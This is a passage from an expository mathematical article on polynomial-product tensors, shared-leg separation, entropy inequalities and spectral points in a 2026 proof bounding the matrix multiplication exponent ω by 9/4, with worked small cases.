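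The polynomial fq is too long for the empty space, so it overlaps fg₁ at its lower end and fg₃ at its upper end. In both overlaps, fq is multiplied by ε, so it vanishes in the limit. The empty space contains only εfq, so dividing by ε there recovers without error the coefficients of fq at positions a − 1 to a + b − 2, which are the b coefficients of the middle product.

With f = 2 + 3t, g₁ = 5 + 4t, q = 1 + 4t + 5t² and g₃ = 1 + t, one multiplication of f by a polynomial of length 7 gives the following coefficients:

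| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of fg | 10 | 23 | 12 + 2ε | 11ε | 22ε | 2 + 15ε | 5 | 3 |

As ε goes to 0, the entries in the first three positions give the coefficients of fg₁ = 10 + 23t + 12t², and those in the last three give the coefficients of fg₃ = 2 + 5t + 3t². The entries in positions 3 and 4, divided by ε, give 11 and 22, the coefficients of the middle product of f and q.

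Write P′(a,b) for the middle product tensor, that is, P(a,b) with its second and third legs exchanged. The tripling degeneration is

P(a,b) ⊕₁ P′(a,b) ⊕₁ P(a,b) ⊴ P(a,3b+a−1).

Pass identifies it as Lemma 4.2 of OpenAI's October preprint and generalises it to c + 2 products from c. The short products can also have different lengths. Doğan and colleagues show that P(a,a+b+c+d−1) yields ordinary products of lengths b and d and a middle product with c outputs.

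### The case a = b = 3

For a = b = 3, the long product is P(3,11), with 11 right inputs and 13 outputs. In the grid below, each row represents a coefficient of g and each column a coefficient of fg. A digit i means that the column's output includes the row's input multiplied by the coefficient x_i of f. A dot marks an empty cell.

```
          0  1  2  3  4 |  5  6  7 |  8  9 10 11 12
     0    0  1  2  .  . |  .  .  . |  .  .  .  .  .
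     1    .  0  1  2  . |  .  .  . |  .  .  .  .  .
     2    .  .  0  1  2 |  .  .  . |  .  .  .  .  .
         ---------------+----------+---------------
     3    .  .  .  0  1 |  2  .  . |  .  .  .  .  .
     4    .  .  .  .  0 |  1  2  . |  .  .  .  .  .
     5    .  .  .  .  . |  0  1  2 |  .  .  .  .  .
     6    .  .  .  .  . |  .  0  1 |  2  .  .  .  .
     7    .  .  .  .  . |  .  .  0 |  1  2  .  .  .
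         ---------------+----------+---------------
     8    .  .  .  .  . |  .  .  . |  0  1  2  .  .
     9    .  .  .  .  . |  .  .  . |  .  0  1  2  .
    10    .  .  .  .  . |  .  .  . |  .  .  0  1  2
```

The lines cut the grid into nine blocks:

| | Outputs 0–4 | Outputs 5–7 | Outputs 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0–2 | P(3,3) | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 3–7 | * | P′(3,3) | * |
| Inputs 8–10 | 0 | 0 | P(3,3) |

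If we read the middle block's rows from bottom to top and its columns from right to left, its first column is 0, 1, 2 followed by two empty cells, just like the first row of P(3,3). The next two columns match the next two rows, so the block is P(3,3) with right inputs and outputs exchanged.

The stars mark the two blocks where fq overlaps the outer products. They contain six of the table's 33 ones, and each of the three diagonal blocks contains nine. Moving the middle row of blocks to the top and the middle column of blocks to the left makes the table block-triangular, with the middle block in one corner and the two outer products together in the other. Scaling the five middle rows and the ten outer columns each by ε gives the diagonal blocks a factor ε and the starred blocks a factor ε². In terms of subspaces, V₁ consists of the polynomials g whose five middle coefficients are zero.

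### What the identities gain and cost

Interpolation lets us measure the gain, since P(a,b) and P′(a,b) both have border rank a + b − 1. Concavity leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, because the original two products take 2(a + b − 1) multiplications and the products of lengths b + 1 and b − 1 take (a + b) + (a + b − 2). It changes the lengths so that one product is closer to a matrix product and the other is further from one.

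The plain packing gains nothing either. The product of length 2b + a − 1 takes 2(a + b − 1) multiplications, as many as two separate products of length b. Tripling saves a − 1 multiplications, because the long product takes 3b + 2a − 2 and three separate short ones would take 3(a + b − 1). For a = b = 3 this is 13 multiplications instead of 15, and for a = b = 100 it is 498 instead of 597. The whole saving comes from the middle product, which has a + b − 1 right inputs but fits into the a − 1 positions that the plain packing wastes plus b new ones.

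The polynomial g cannot be shorter, because the three products have b + (a + b − 1) + b = 3b + a − 1 right inputs in total, which is exactly the length of g. They also have 3b + 2a − 2 outputs, which is the length of fg. Amanov and colleagues extend the pattern to longer chains in which ordinary and middle products alternate. For example, three ordinary products and two middle products of length 3, all with the same f of length 3, fit into P(3,19), again with no input or output unused.

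For b = 1, all three results are matrix products. P(a,a+2) yields two copies of ⟨a,1,1⟩ and one of ⟨1,a,1⟩. Computing these separately takes 3a multiplications, but the long product takes 2a + 1, so for a = 100 it takes 201 instead of 300. No such saving would be possible if the three products had three different left factors.

Tripling needs a long product to start from, but the easily computed starting tensors P(a,a) have length only a. Concavity supplies the long products. Li, who calls tripling "descent", describes how the two identities work together to reduce products of length b + 1 to length b. Applying concavity to two products of length b + 1 gives one of length b and one of length b + 2. Applying it to two of length b + 2 gives lengths b + 1 and b + 3, and so on upwards. Once a product reaches length 3b + a − 1, tripling reduces it to three products with parameter b. Tallying all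 this by hand is laborious, so the proof instead uses inequalities that the two identities imply.

### Why the shared factor stays fixed

Both identities leave the left input f unchanged, because their linear maps act only on the right inputs and the outputs. We can therefore apply them to some of the products in a larger partial direct sum without changing the rest.

An ordinary reduction does not have this property. For example, the products x₀y and x₀z share the number x₀. On its own, x₀y is equivalent to x₁y, since each is a single multiplication of two numbers. But replacing x₀y with x₁y while leaving x₀z alone gives two independent products with different left inputs, which cannot be obtained from x₀y and x₀z. More generally, Doğan and colleagues point out that reductions of the individual summands may require different maps on the leg that the summands share.

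No such conflict can arise when the maps leave the shared leg untouched. A degeneration multiplies its result by some power of ε, so Amanov and colleagues multiply the right inputs of all other products in the sum by the same power, which gives every result the same order in ε. For example, three applications of concavity to four copies of P(a,a) with a common f change the lengths from a, a, a, a to a + 2, a, a − 1, a − 1. Each application changes two products and leaves the other two as they are. Tripling then cuts the product of length a + 2 into three matrix products without affecting the other three.

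The requirement also rules out reversing f's coefficients to put the middle product in its usual form, because the other products in the sum use f in its original order. Amanov and colleagues instead reverse the right inputs and the outputs, as in the middle block of P(3,11). This has the same effect without changing f.

The identities leave f fixed, so its length a never decreases. Exchanging the first two legs in the same identities makes f one of the polynomials whose lengths change, so f can be shortened too.

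## Separating products that share an input

Concavity and tripling turn polynomial products into matrix products, but these still share the left factor f. For example, tripling cuts P(a,a+2) into two copies of ⟨a,1,1⟩ and one of ⟨1,a,1⟩. The copies of ⟨a,1,1⟩ each multiply the column f by a number, so they merge into ⟨a,1,2⟩, the product of f and a row of two numbers. The copy of ⟨1,a,1⟩ takes the dot product of f with a vector, which treats f as a row. No single matrix product uses f in both ways, so what remains is the partial direct sum

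⟨a,1,2⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,a,1⟩.

Schönhage's theorem, which turns direct sums of matrix products into bounds on ω, does not apply to products that share an input. Discarding the dot product to keep a single matrix product would lose the saving, because P(a,a+2) takes 2a + 1 multiplications, while ⟨a,1,2⟩ alone takes 2a.

Nesting the shared products in themselves, by taking tensor powers, does not separate them either. In the smallest example, from Amanov and colleagues, ⟨1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1⟩ and all its tensor powers have one left input, while ⟨1⟩ ⊕ ⟨1⟩ has two. Separating the products therefore requires another source of left inputs.

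One way to give each product its own left input is to run the shared computation several times. Suppose it applies m products T₁, …, T_m to one left input. We can run it with left input x₁ and keep only the result of T₁, then run it with x₂ and keep only the result of T₂, and so on. Each run uses only one of the m products it computes. The separation step wastes far fewer products. OpenAI's original version uses a fifth of the products it computes, and later versions use more than half.

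### Weights that match inputs to products

In the version by Amanov and colleagues, the separation step is the degeneration

(T₁ ⊕ … ⊕ T_m) ⊗ P(1,t) ⊴ (T₁ ⊕₁ … ⊕₁ T_m) ⊗ P(m,t),

which holds for every length t ≥ 1. On the right-hand side, the left input is a polynomial in a new variable s, with m coefficients x₁, …, x_m. Each coefficient is a complete left input for the products T₁, …, T_m, and all the products share the whole polynomial. The right input of each T_ℓ is a polynomial with t coefficients. On the left-hand side, T_ℓ uses only x_ℓ and combines it with t right inputs separately, since P(1,t) is ⟨1,1,t⟩.

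To get from one to the other, we need to keep the terms in which T_ℓ uses x_ℓ and suppress those in which it uses some other x_i. Scaling by powers of ε does this if the total exponent is

(i − ℓ)² = i² − 2iℓ + ℓ²,

because this is zero for i = ℓ and positive otherwise. The difficulty is the mixed term −2iℓ. All m products share x_i, so its weight cannot depend on ℓ. The weight of a right input can depend on ℓ but not on i.

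Polynomial multiplication gets around this because the position of an output depends on i. If we number coefficients from 1 in this section, the i-th left coefficient and the j-th right coefficient contribute to output k = i + j − 1. A weight of −2ℓk on the outputs of T_ℓ therefore supplies −2iℓ, together with an unwanted −2ℓ(j − 1). The right input can cancel the unwanted part, since its weight may depend on both ℓ and j. The weights are

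- i² for the left coefficient x_i,
- ℓ² + 2ℓ(j − 1) for the j-th right coefficient of T_ℓ,
- −2ℓk for the k-th output coefficient of T_ℓ.

They add up to

i² + ℓ² + 2ℓ(j − 1) − 2ℓ(i + j − 1) = (i − ℓ)².

As ε goes to 0, only the terms with i = ℓ remain. For each j, position ℓ + j − 1 then contains only the result of T_ℓ. *Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors via Completely Positive Bounds* (2026) extends this construction to tensors with more than three legs, separating all the shared legs at once.

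### Two products worked out

Suppose the shared computation takes an a-by-a matrix F and two vectors v and w, and returns Fv and Fᵀw, where Fᵀ is the transpose of F. The second tensor power of ⟨a,1,1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,a,1⟩ contains this pair, with F as its left input. Using ⟨a,1,1⟩ on the rows and ⟨1,a,1⟩ on the columns gives Fv, and the opposite order gives Fᵀw. Both are matrix-vector products of the same size, but we cannot merge them into F[v w] because one of them needs the transpose.

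We want to use F₁ for the first kind of product and an unrelated matrix F₂ for the second, with two vectors each. With m = t = 2, the weights above give the polynomials

- F(s) = εF₁ + ε⁴F₂s
- v(s) = εv₁ + ε³v₂s
- w(s) = ε⁴w₁ + ε⁸w₂s

We multiply F(s) by v(s) and F(s)ᵀ by w(s). Then we scale the three coefficients of F(s)v(s) by ε⁻², ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻⁶, and those of F(s)ᵀw(s) by ε⁻⁴, ε⁻⁸ and ε⁻¹²:

| Coefficient of | F(s)v(s), scaled | F(s)ᵀw(s), scaled |
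|---|---|---|
| 1 | F₁v₁ | εF₁ᵀw₁ |
| s | F₁v₂ + εF₂v₁ | F₂ᵀw₁ + εF₁ᵀw₂ |
| s² | εF₂v₂ | F₂ᵀw₂ |

Every term that pairs a vector with the wrong matrix has a factor of ε, so it vanishes as ε → 0, and the table then contains F₁v₁, F₁v₂, F₂ᵀw₁ and F₂ᵀw₂. Since F₂ is independent of F₁, we can rename F₂ᵀ as a new matrix G. This gives two separate matrix products, F₁[v₁ v₂] and G[w₁ w₂], both of type ⟨a,a,2⟩.

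Three runs of the shared computation are enough if we use interpolation. We evaluate F(s), v(s) and w(s) at 0, 1 and infinity, and one run at each point computes both F(s)v(s) and F(s)ᵀw(s). If we kept only one result from each run, we would need four runs.

### What the separation costs

Now take h products and h right inputs for each, so that m = t = h. The auxiliary factor P(h,h) takes 2h − 1 multiplications, and each of these becomes one run of the shared computation. Let Y be the partial direct sum, and suppose that all its summands have the same shape M up to relabelling. Then

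⟨h⟩ ⊗ M ⊗ ⟨1,1,h⟩ ⊴ ⟨2h−1⟩ ⊗ Y.

Fewer than 2h copies of Y therefore give h separate copies of M, each enlarged by ⟨1,1,h⟩. The 2h − 1 runs compute h(2h − 1) products, of which h², just over half, are wanted. For h = 10, separation takes 19 runs, while keeping only one product per run would take 100.

For equal products, Schönhage's theorem depends only on the cost per product. If Y takes R multiplications, each enlarged copy of M accounts for (2h − 1)R/h of them, which is less than 2R. A factor of 2 would ruin most bounds if we had to pay it at every level of a recursion. In the 2026 proof, however, Y is part of a high tensor power T^⊗N, and we separate only once, after forming the power. If T takes R multiplications, the cost per copy is below

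2R^N = (2^(1/N)·R)^N.

The overhead for each of the N factors is 2^(1/N), which is about 1.007 for N = 100 and tends to 1 as N grows. It would also tend to 1 with any other positive constant in place of 2.

The unwanted terms contain powers of ε with exponents up to (h − 1)², and h grows exponentially with N in the construction. But this maximum is constant for any fixed N, so converting the finished identity into an exact one does not affect the matrix multiplication exponent either.

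### Choosing terms with the same composition

The accounting above assumed summands of equal shape. Concavity and tripling produce unequal ones, such as

T = ⟨a,1,c⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,a,d⟩,

where c and d count the merged copies. High tensor powers solve this problem as well. If we expand T^⊗N, we get one term for every word of N letters, where the letter 1 stands for ⟨a,1,c⟩ and the letter 2 for ⟨1,a,d⟩. All 2^N terms share the left leg and are otherwise separate, so the power is again a partial direct sum.

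The shape of a term depends only on how often each letter occurs in its word, that is, on the word's composition. With k letters 1 and N − k letters 2, the shape is

M = ⟨a^k, a^(N−k), c^k d^(N−k)⟩.

We choose one k, set the right inputs of all other terms to zero and ignore their outputs. This leaves h = "N choose k" = N!/(k!(N − k)!) terms. For N = 3 and k = 2, *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (Uznański, 2026) lists the three words 112, 121 and 211.

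These terms perform the same kind of matrix multiplication, but they arrange the entries of the shared left input in different orders, just as Fv and Fᵀw do. Once the separation step has given each term its own left input, we can reorder the entries of each one independently. The result is h separate copies of

⟨a^k, a^(N−k), h·c^k d^(N−k)⟩.

These matrices are not square, but only the product of their three dimensions matters. Nesting ⟨n,m,p⟩ with its versions in all six orders of the legs gives a square product of side (nmp)². (This raises the overhead from below 2 to below 2⁶ = 64, which also vanishes as N grows.) For the separated copies, the product of the dimensions is

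a^N · h·c^k d^(N−k).

By the binomial theorem, the N + 1 numbers h·c^k d^(N−k) for k = 0, …, N add up to (c + d)^N, so the largest is at least (c + d)^N/(N + 1). After taking N-th roots, each factor of the power contributes a(c + d) in the limit, which is the product of the dimensions of ⟨a,1,c+d⟩. So after nesting in all six leg orders, the two unequal products contribute as much as they would if they could merge.

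For the summands ⟨a,1,2⟩ and ⟨1,a,1⟩ of P(a,a+2), we have c = 2 and d = 1. With N = 3, the four possible compositions give

| Letters 1 in the word | Number of words | c^k d^(N−k) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The products add up to 27 = 3³. The best composition contributes 12, or 12^(1/3) ≈ 2.29 per factor. This value rises to about 2.82 for N = 30 and 2.97 for N = 300, approaching c + d = 3. Without separation, we could use only one kind of summand, and the best value per factor would be 2.

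### The entropy inequality

The same selection works for any number of summands. Let q₁, …, q_m be the fractions of a word's letters that stand for T₁, …, T_m. The number of words with this composition is

h = N! / ((q₁N)! ⋯ (q_mN)!).

For large N it grows like e^(N·H(q)), up to factors that do not affect the N-th root. Here

H(q) = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + q_m ln q_m)

is the entropy of the fractions. It is zero if all letters are the same, and it is largest, at ln m, if all m letters are equally frequent.

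OpenAI's October preprint expresses the resulting gain through spectral points, numerical measures λ of tensors that add over direct sums, multiply over tensor products and never rise under a reduction. For each λ there is a number p between 0 and 1 such that λ(⟨1,1,n⟩) = n^p for every n. If T is the partial direct sum of nonzero tensors T₁, …, T_m sharing their left input, then

λ(T) ≥ e^(p·H(q)) · λ(T₁)^(q₁) ⋯ λ(T_m)^(q_m)

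for every choice of fractions q. In words, the measure of a partial direct sum is at least a weighted geometric mean of the measures of its summands, multiplied by a bonus that grows with the entropy of the weights. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of OpenAI's release, calls this the shared-leg entropy inequality.

It follows from the separation step in two lines. Applying λ to the h selected terms of T^⊗N gives

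h · h^p · λ(T₁)^(q₁N) ⋯ λ(T_m)^(q_mN) ≤ (2h − 1)·λ(T)^N.

The factor h on the left comes from the h separate copies, and the factor h^p comes from enlarging each copy by ⟨1,1,h⟩. Dividing by 2h − 1 and taking N-th roots removes the constant and turns h^p into e^(p·H(q)).

The number p determines how much the summands add to one another. If p = 0, the bonus is always 1, and the inequality only guarantees that λ(T) is at least the largest λ(T_i). If p = 1, the best choice of q gives

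λ(T) ≥ λ(T₁) + … + λ(T_m),

as if the products had separate left inputs. This uses a standard identity that Doğan and colleagues derive from the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means: for positive numbers a₁, …, a_m, the maximum of e^(H(q))·a₁^(q₁) ⋯ a_m^(q_m) over all q is their sum. For 2 and 1, the best fractions are 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy factor is then about 1.890 and the geometric mean about 1.587, and their product is 3, the limit in the example above. For p between 0 and 1, the same identity yields an inequality for sums of λ(T_i)^(1/p), the form that the derivation of 9/4 uses.

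### From roots of unity to interpolation

OpenAI's preprint separates products in a different way from the version above. According to Xie, it takes 5h copies of the partial direct sum and attaches auxiliary labels u to the right inputs and v to the outputs. In each copy, the construction scales the inputs and outputs by powers of a root of unity, a number z with z^(5h) = 1. Adding up the copies works like a finite Fourier transform, in which all terms cancel except those with

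u − v + 2(i − ℓ) = 0.

For these terms, the weights i², ℓu − ℓ² and −ℓv add up to (i − ℓ)², so scaling by powers of ε keeps exactly the terms with i = ℓ. Like P(m,t) in the later version, the Fourier step imposes a linear relation on the labels of the three legs, which produces the mixed term −2iℓ. In polynomial multiplication, the relation k = i + j − 1 holds automatically.

The complex numbers have enough roots of unity, but some fields do not. In characteristic 5, where 5 = 0, the polynomial z⁵ − 1 equals (z − 1)⁵, so its only root is 1. The equation z^(5h) = 1 therefore has at most h distinct solutions, however large the field is.

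Houxi Lü removed this obstacle in a paper dated 9 October 2026, a week after the date on OpenAI's preprint. Lü (2026), in *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication*, encodes the left inputs as values of a polynomial instead of as its coefficients. For the matrices F₁ and F₂, we can use the points 0 and 1 and set

F(s) = F₁ + (F₂ − F₁)s,

so that F(0) = F₁ and F(1) = F₂. To multiply F₁ by v₁ and v₂, put v(s) = v₁ + v₂s/ε and substitute s = εu, where u is a new variable. The product becomes

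F(s)v(s) = F₁v₁ + (F₁v₂ + ε(F₂ − F₁)v₁)u + ε(F₂ − F₁)v₂u².

As ε goes to 0, the two lowest coefficients become F₁v₁ and F₁v₂. The substitution keeps s near 0, where F(s) is nearly constant but v(s) still varies enough to encode two vectors. For F₂ᵀ, we work near 1 instead, setting w(s) = w₁ + w₂(s − 1)/ε and s = 1 + εu.

With h left inputs and n right inputs for each, all the products have degree at most h + n − 2 in s. Interpolation recovers them from h + n − 1 runs of the shared computation, or 2h − 1 instead of 5h when n = h. Uznański needs 2h runs, using a finite geometric sum, and Pass uses a similar interpolation for his explicit algorithm. Lü's construction also lowers the highest power of ε in the error terms from (h − 1)² to h − 1. Neither saving improves the exponent, because constant factors such as 5 and 2 disappear in high tensor powers.

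The new construction works over every field with at least h + n − 1 elements, and therefore over every infinite field. Lü also checked the rest of OpenAI's argument for steps that might fail in positive characteristic. The factorials that count words cause no problem, even though dividing by 5! makes no sense in characteristic 5, because they only count terms and enter inequalities between real numbers. The algorithm never divides by them in the field. Concavity and tripling do not depend on the characteristic either. Lü concluded that ω ≤ 9/4 over every algebraically closed field, and credited two language models, GPT 6.1 Sol and Deepseek V4.1 Flash, with filling a gap in an earlier proof.

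The version with P(m,t) works over fields of any size. Its weights involve only powers of the formal parameter ε, and P(h,h) has border rank 2h − 1 over every field, so Amanov and colleagues can separate products directly even over the field with two elements.

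## A small case worked by hand

With a left factor of length 2, we can carry out the whole construction on paper. Amanov and colleagues work through such an example, starting from P(2,2), which Karatsuba's scheme computes with three multiplications:

P(2,2) ⊴ ⟨3⟩.

Four copies of P(2,2) with the same left factor f = x₀ + x₁t form P(2,2) ⊗ ⟨1,1,4⟩, which is a degeneration of ⟨3⟩ ⊗ ⟨1,1,4⟩.

### One round

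Three applications of concavity and one of tripling turn the four copies into matrix products and a single P(2,2):

1. P(2,2) ⊕₁ P(2,2) ⊕₁ P(2,2) ⊕₁ P(2,2)
2. P(2,1) ⊕₁ P(2,3) ⊕₁ P(2,3) ⊕₁ P(2,1), by concavity on the first pair and on the second pair
3. P(2,1) ⊕₁ P(2,2) ⊕₁ P(2,4) ⊕₁ P(2,1), by concavity on the two products of length 3
4. P(2,1) ⊕₁ P(2,2) ⊕₁ P(2,1) ⊕₁ P′(2,1) ⊕₁ P(2,1) ⊕₁ P(2,1), by tripling P(2,4)
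5. ⟨2,1,4⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,2,1⟩ ⊕₁ P(2,2), by merging the four copies of P(2,1) = ⟨2,1,1⟩

Every line has eight right inputs and twelve outputs, so no step leaves a position unused.

Chaining the encodings of these steps gives explicit formulas for the round. The eight right inputs are four numbers p₁, …, p₄ that multiply f, two numbers q₀ and q₁ for the dot product x₀q₁ + x₁q₀, and a polynomial r = r₀ + r₁t. We pack them into four polynomials of length 2:

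- g₁ = ε²p₃ + (ε³q₀ − εr₀ − p₁)t
- g₂ = p₁ + (ε³q₁ − εr₁)t
- g₃ = εr₀ + (εr₁ − p₂)t
- g₄ = p₂ + ε²p₄t

After multiplying each of them by f, we recover the results as follows. As ε goes to 0, fg₂ tends to p₁f and fg₄ tends to p₂f, while (fg₃ + t·fg₄)/ε tends to fr. The remaining results come from the combination

(fg₁ + t·fg₂ + t·fg₃ + t²·fg₄)/ε² = f·(p₃ + εq₀t + εq₁t² + p₄t³),

in which all terms with p₁, p₂ and r cancel. For f = 2 + 3t, p₃ = 3, p₄ = 4, q₀ = 5 and q₁ = 6, the right-hand side is

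6 + (9 + 10ε)t + 27εt² + (8 + 18ε)t³ + 12t⁴.

In the limit, the first two coefficients give 3f = 6 + 9t and the last two give 4f = 8 + 12t. The middle coefficient divided by ε is the dot product, 2·6 + 3·5 = 27.

The four products fg₁, …, fg₄ take 12 multiplications. Computing the results separately would take 13 (eight for the four multiples of f, two for the dot product and three for fr), so the round saves one.

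### Repeating the round

The P(2,2) left over from one round can go into the next, so each later round needs only three new copies. After k rounds we have used 4 + 3(k − 1) = 3k + 1 copies. Dropping the last P(2,2) leaves

⟨2,1,4k⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,2,k⟩ ⊴ ⟨3⟩ ⊗ ⟨1,1,3k+1⟩.

For k = 2, for example, seven copies yield ⟨2,1,8⟩ and ⟨1,2,2⟩.

### Making the products square

The exponent ω concerns square matrices, and these products are long and thin. To make them square, we again nest a tensor with its versions in all six orders of the legs, a step that Amanov and colleagues call symmetrisation. The six versions of ⟨2,1,4⟩ are

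⟨2,1,4⟩, ⟨2,4,1⟩, ⟨1,2,4⟩, ⟨1,4,2⟩, ⟨4,1,2⟩ and ⟨4,2,1⟩.

Each of the numbers 1, 2 and 4 appears twice in every position, so the tensor product is ⟨64,64,64⟩, with 64 = (2·1·4)². The same operation turns ⟨r⟩ into ⟨r⁶⟩. If ⟨n,m,p⟩ takes r multiplications, then a square product of side (nmp)² takes r⁶, and hence

ω ≤ log r⁶ / log (nmp)² = 3 log r / log(nmp).

Li traces this rule for rectangular matrices to work by Bini and others from 1979 and 1980. In the paper's own proof, Li combines only three of the six versions, those that rotate the legs. The result is a method for multiplying square matrices of side nmp with r³ multiplications, which gives the same bound.

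In our example, symmetrisation turns ⟨3⟩ into ⟨729⟩ and ⟨1,1,3k+1⟩ into a square product of side (3k + 1)². The other side of the relation is a partial direct sum with two summands. In high tensor powers, the separation step lets them contribute as much as one matrix product whose dimensions multiply to 2(4k + k) = 10k, so symmetrising this sum yields a square product of side (10k)².

We write S ≲ T if high tensor powers of T reduce to the same powers of S, up to an extra cost that becomes negligible per factor. The result is then

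⟨(10k)², (10k)², (10k)²⟩ ≲ ⟨729⟩ ⊗ ⟨(3k+1)², (3k+1)², (3k+1)²⟩.

### The catalyst

The last relation reduces one large matrix product to 729 smaller ones, as in Strassen's block recursion. What matters for the exponent is the ratio of the sides. Write

C = ⟨(3k+1)², (3k+1)², (3k+1)²⟩ and c = 10k/(3k + 1).

The large product is then ⟨c²,c²,c²⟩ ⊗ C. (If c² is not a whole number, Amanov and colleagues first take tensor powers and then round down, which costs nothing in the limit.) The relation becomes

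⟨c²,c²,c²⟩ ⊗ C ≲ ⟨729⟩ ⊗ C.

C appears on both sides, so it acts as a catalyst that we can use again. The first application turns ⟨729⟩ ⊗ ⟨729⟩ ⊗ C into ⟨c²,c²,c²⟩ ⊗ ⟨729⟩ ⊗ C, and the second turns that into ⟨c⁴,c⁴,c⁴⟩ ⊗ C. After j applications, 729^j copies of C have yielded a product of side c^(2j), together with one C that we can discard.

Only now do we replace C by ordinary multiplications. The school method needs (3k + 1)⁶ of them, for a total of

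(3k + 1)⁶ · 729^j.

The first factor does not depend on j, so its j-th root tends to 1. Li uses this argument to show that any nonzero common factor cancels from such a relation. Here it leaves ⟨c²,c²,c²⟩ ≲ ⟨729⟩, and therefore

ω ≤ log 729 / log c² = 3 log 3 / log(10k/(3k + 1)).

| Rounds k | Copies of P(2,2) | Ratio c | Bound on ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.597 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 34 | 3.235 | 2.8071 |
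| 100 | 301 | 3.322 | 2.745 |
| k → ∞ | | 10/3 | 2.737 |

A single round gives a useless bound, because we throw away one P(2,2) after paying for four. Three rounds only match the school method. From the eleventh round on, the bound is below Strassen's log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8074, and in the limit it is

ω ≤ 3 log 3 / log(10/3) < 2.74.

Cancelling the catalyst accounts for most of this improvement. We could instead have replaced ⟨1,1,3k+1⟩ by 3k + 1 ordinary multiplications at the start. The pair of products would then take 3(3k + 1) multiplications, and the bound would be 3 log(9k + 3)/log(10k). Its smallest value, at k = 20, is about 2.95. Using the catalyst takes fewer multiplications because symmetrisation turns it into a square matrix product, which the recursion can compute.

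Li's catalytic value is a numerical measure of tensors that incorporates the cancellation. It is the largest factor by which a tensor can increase the product nmp of a matrix product's dimensions, per copy of the tensor used. For P(2,2) it is at least 10/3. Doğan and colleagues use a related measure that symmetrises the tensor first and also allows direct sums.

Without symmetrisation, cancelling a catalyst needs more care, since nmp can grow even if one of the three dimensions shrinks and so rounds down to zero. Li shows that this cannot happen if the catalytic value exceeds the size of the tensor's longest leg. The longest leg of P(2,2) has three entries, so each of nm, mp and np grows by a factor of at most 3 per copy. If nmp grows by a factor of 10/3, each dimension must grow by a factor of at least 10/9. High powers of P(2,2) therefore yield large matrix products without a catalyst,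 though not necessarily square ones.

### Starting from P(2,4)

In the first route, P(2,4) appears only as an intermediate step. But interpolation computes it directly with five multiplications, and tripling then gives

⟨2,1,2⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,2,1⟩ ⊴ P(2,4) ⊴ ⟨5⟩.

In polynomials, this is the product f·(p₃ + εq₀t + εq₁t² + p₄t³) from the first round. There is only one copy, so we need neither repeated rounds nor a catalyst. The two summands contribute as much as a matrix product whose dimensions multiply to 2(2 + 1) = 6, and the bound is

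ω ≤ 3 log 5 / log 6 < 2.695.

After symmetrisation, this corresponds to 5⁶ = 15,625 multiplications for 36 × 36 matrices, while the school method uses 46,656. The comparison holds only in the limit of high tensor powers.

The second start is better because the first one produces more thin products directly. Three copies of P(2,2) have the same total length as one P(2,4) and two copies of P(2,1). The P(2,4) saves multiplications, but each P(2,1) takes two multiplications to produce ⟨2,1,1⟩, as in the school method. P(2,3) lies in between. By concavity, three copies of it become two copies of P(2,4) and one P(2,1), which contribute 6 + 6 + 2 = 14, or 14/3 per copy. With four multiplications per copy, the bound is 3 log 4 / log(14/3), or about 2.700.

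### Finding a good order of moves

Even for P(2,2), the sequence above is not the most economical. A construction by Pass, which generalises tripling, needs only three copies and leaves nothing over. In this small case, the three encoded polynomials are

- e₁ = p₁ + (εq₀ − p₂)t
- e₂ = p₂ + (εq₁ − p₃)t
- e₃ = p₃ − p₄t

The terms with p₂ and p₃ cancel in the combination

e₁ + t·e₂ + t²·e₃ = p₁ + εq₀t + εq₁t² − p₄t³.

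Multiplying by f and reading off coefficients gives p₁f, p₄f and the dot product. With p₄f known, fe₃ gives p₃f, and then fe₂ gives p₂f. Three copies of P(2,2) therefore yield ⟨2,1,4⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,2,1⟩, and the ratio c is immediately 10/3. The four-copy rounds only approach this ratio as the number of rounds grows.

This shortcut simplifies the derivation but does not improve the bound, and switching to P(2,4) lowers it only from 2.737 to 2.695. Both values are below Strassen's 2.81 but far above the laser method's 2.3712. Getting below 2.3712 takes much longer polynomials, for which the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Each product in a partial direct sum has its own choice of moves, and a step that looks wasteful may turn out to help many steps later. One may also take tensor powers or exchange legs between moves. Amanov and colleagues call finding the best combination "a daunting task",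 and their proof of 9/4 uses spectral points to avoid the search.

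## How the number 9/4 comes out

OpenAI's October proof uses the theory of the asymptotic spectrum, which Volker Strassen published in 1988, to avoid searching for the best sequence of moves. In this theory, a measure assigns a number to each tensor, and every identity between tensors becomes an inequality between their numbers. A bound on ω then follows from inequalities that hold for every possible measure. In their survey, Wigderson and Zuiddam (2025) trace the theory to three papers from 1986 to 1991, in which Strassen tried to understand the best possible algorithm for multiplying matrices.

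### Spectral points

A spectral point φ assigns a nonnegative real number φ(T) to every tensor T in such a way that

- φ(⟨1⟩) = 1,
- φ(S ⊕ T) = φ(S) + φ(T),
- φ(S ⊗ T) = φ(S)·φ(T),
- φ(S) ≤ φ(T) whenever S ≤ T.

These are the functions written λ in the entropy inequality. Doğan and colleagues note that OpenAI calls them tensor characters. Together they form the asymptotic spectrum.

Matrix rank provides the simplest examples. Lay a tensor's table out flat, with one row for each left input and one column for each pair of a right input and an output, and take the rank of the resulting matrix. For P(2,2), the two rows are

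- x₀: 1 0 0 0 1 0
- x₁: 0 1 0 0 0 1

and the rank is 2. Flattening a direct sum produces a matrix with two diagonal blocks, so the ranks add. Flattening a tensor product produces the Kronecker product of two matrices, so the ranks multiply. Linear maps on the legs multiply the flattened matrix from the left and the right, which cannot increase its rank. Using right inputs or outputs as rows gives two more spectral points. Their values at P(2,2) are 2 and 3.

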